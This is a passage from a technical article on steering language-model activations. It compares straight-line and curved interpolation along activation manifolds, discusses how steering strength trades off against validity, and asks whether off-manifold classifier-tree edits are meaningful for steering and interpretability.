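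They then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points between one answer's average activation and another's, along either the straight line or the curve. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how natural the outputs were by fitting another curve to the model's ordinary answer probabilities and adding up each path's distance from it. They call this total the energy, and lower energy means more natural outputs. They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that produce it. The R² columns show how closely the paths from that search and the straight-line paths each follow the curve through the activations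 (1 is a perfect match).

| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, curve | R², paths found from outputs | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The straight line and the curve meet at their endpoints and differ only between them, where a minimal edit usually stops. If a linear probe's boundary lies halfway between the average activations for Monday and Thursday, the minimal edit from Monday's average ends at the midpoint, where the straight line is furthest from the circle. A tree edit may stop elsewhere, but it also ends just past a boundary rather than at a typical activation for the new label.

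An edit that moves activations off the curve can cause an unintended change as well as the intended one. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 300 and standard deviation 100. The model learned to predict further numbers with about the same distribution. Adding half the difference-of-means vector towards a mean of 700 could bring the predicted mean to about 500, but also made the predictions much more spread out. Following a curve through the activations for intermediate means kept their standard deviation much closer to 100.

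However, staying close to the activation data does not guarantee that an edit has an effect. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) repeated the four tasks with paths learned by neural networks, without labels for individual prompts. A network trained only to preserve the geometry of the activations produced paths that barely steered the model. A network trained on differences between the model's outputs produced paths that reliably steered it to the target answer on all four tasks. The model's outputs along these paths were more natural than along the straight line and the fitted curve for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages.

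The comparison between the two networks isn't quite fair, because the successful one replaced all 4,096 coordinates of the activation, while the other changed only 64 principal components. Oozeer and colleagues treat the smooth manifold as a useful approximation. They don't claim that a true one exists, because their data consist of a few hundred distinct facts, each in about 21 wordings.

These experiments all involve concepts with a known order, and they measure the next token or number. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether more abstract concepts have a similar geometry and how their results extend to longer text.

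### What happens as steering gets stronger

A linear steering vector usually works better as its strength increases, up to a point, after which the text becomes incoherent. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, attribute this to activations leaving the manifold where natural activations lie. They give the model a question with two reference answers, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite. They define "preference" as the log-odds of the first answer against the second, and "utility" as the log-odds that the model gives either answer rather than anything else.

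Their model assumes that the later layers process natural activations reliably and become less reliable as activations move away from the manifold. At strength m, the remaining validity is

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p),

where m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, and L and p control how quickly validity falls. Preference then follows

(αm + β) D(m) + b,

where α measures how well the edit lines up with the direction the network uses for the concept, and β and b depend on the starting point. Utility has the same form without the αm term, because Xu and colleagues assume that the steering vector affects it only through the loss of validity.

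With made-up values of α = 1, β = b = m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, the model gives:

| Strength | Validity | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

Preference grows almost in proportion to strength at first, and peaks at the point where half the validity is gone.

Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using steering vectors and two kinds of weight change. The curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. This is good evidence for the shape of the trade-off but weaker evidence for its cause. They didn't measure the distance to a manifold, and their preference curve has nine adjustable parameters when it covers both positive and negative strengths. Their measure of utility also falls when the model gives a different but good answer.

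Still, the formula helps separate the objections to a tree edit. An off-manifold edit has a low D, whereas a classifier-specific edit may have a high D and an α near zero. Making an edit with α near zero stronger only reduces its validity, so it won't work at any strength.

### Does leaving the manifold condemn a tree edit?

If ordinary steering vectors work even though they produce activations that no prompt can reach, being off-manifold isn't enough to disqualify a tree edit. Judged by length alone, a tree edit may even stay closer to natural activations than a steering vector does. Shih and colleagues needed vectors many times as long as the natural difference to restore a task, while the five-coordinate tree edit in the earlier example was about a tenth as long as the difference between the class means.

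This reply answers an objection but doesn't show that tree edits work. We accept that difference-of-means vectors can be useful because researchers have measured their effects on text, and there is no such evidence yet for tree edits. A tree edit could also move activations off-manifold in a worse direction than a steering vector of the same length, because it may change a few coordinates without changing the others that normally vary with them.

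The objection is also more serious for interpretability than for steering. When we steer a model to write more cheerfully, it may not matter that no prompt produces the same activation, provided the text is good. But an off-manifold edit can mislead us if we want to learn how the model handles cheerful text because, as Mishra and colleagues warn, it may reveal a computation that the model never carries out on ordinary prompts.

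### Very small edits

An edit of length 0.67 can move a natural activation at most 0.67 from the manifold. If an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, two random activations are typically about 90 apart, so the edited activation is far closer to its starting point than to almost any other real activation. Real coordinates are correlated, so the typical distance is probably smaller, and even a short edit can be extreme in a direction in which activations hardly vary. But many short tree edits would probably pass any ordinary test of whether an activation looks natural, including an isolation forest.

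The shortest edits are the least likely to be off-manifold but probably the most likely to be classifier-specific. If a threshold happens to lie near the starting activation, a small edit can flip the trees' label with little effect on the later layers. Sarfati and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 that found "activation plateaus", where small steps hardly changed the output. An edit within such a plateau can flip the label while leaving the output almost unchanged.

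A larger edit may move the activation off the plateau, but it also moves it further from the data. A useful comparison is to replace the activation with the nearest real one that the trees assign the target label. This replacement is natural by construction, though it also carries other information from its source text. If the replacement changes the behaviour as intended and the tree edit doesn't, the edit has probably left out something the network's behaviour depends on. If neither works, keeping the edit closer to the data is unlikely to help.
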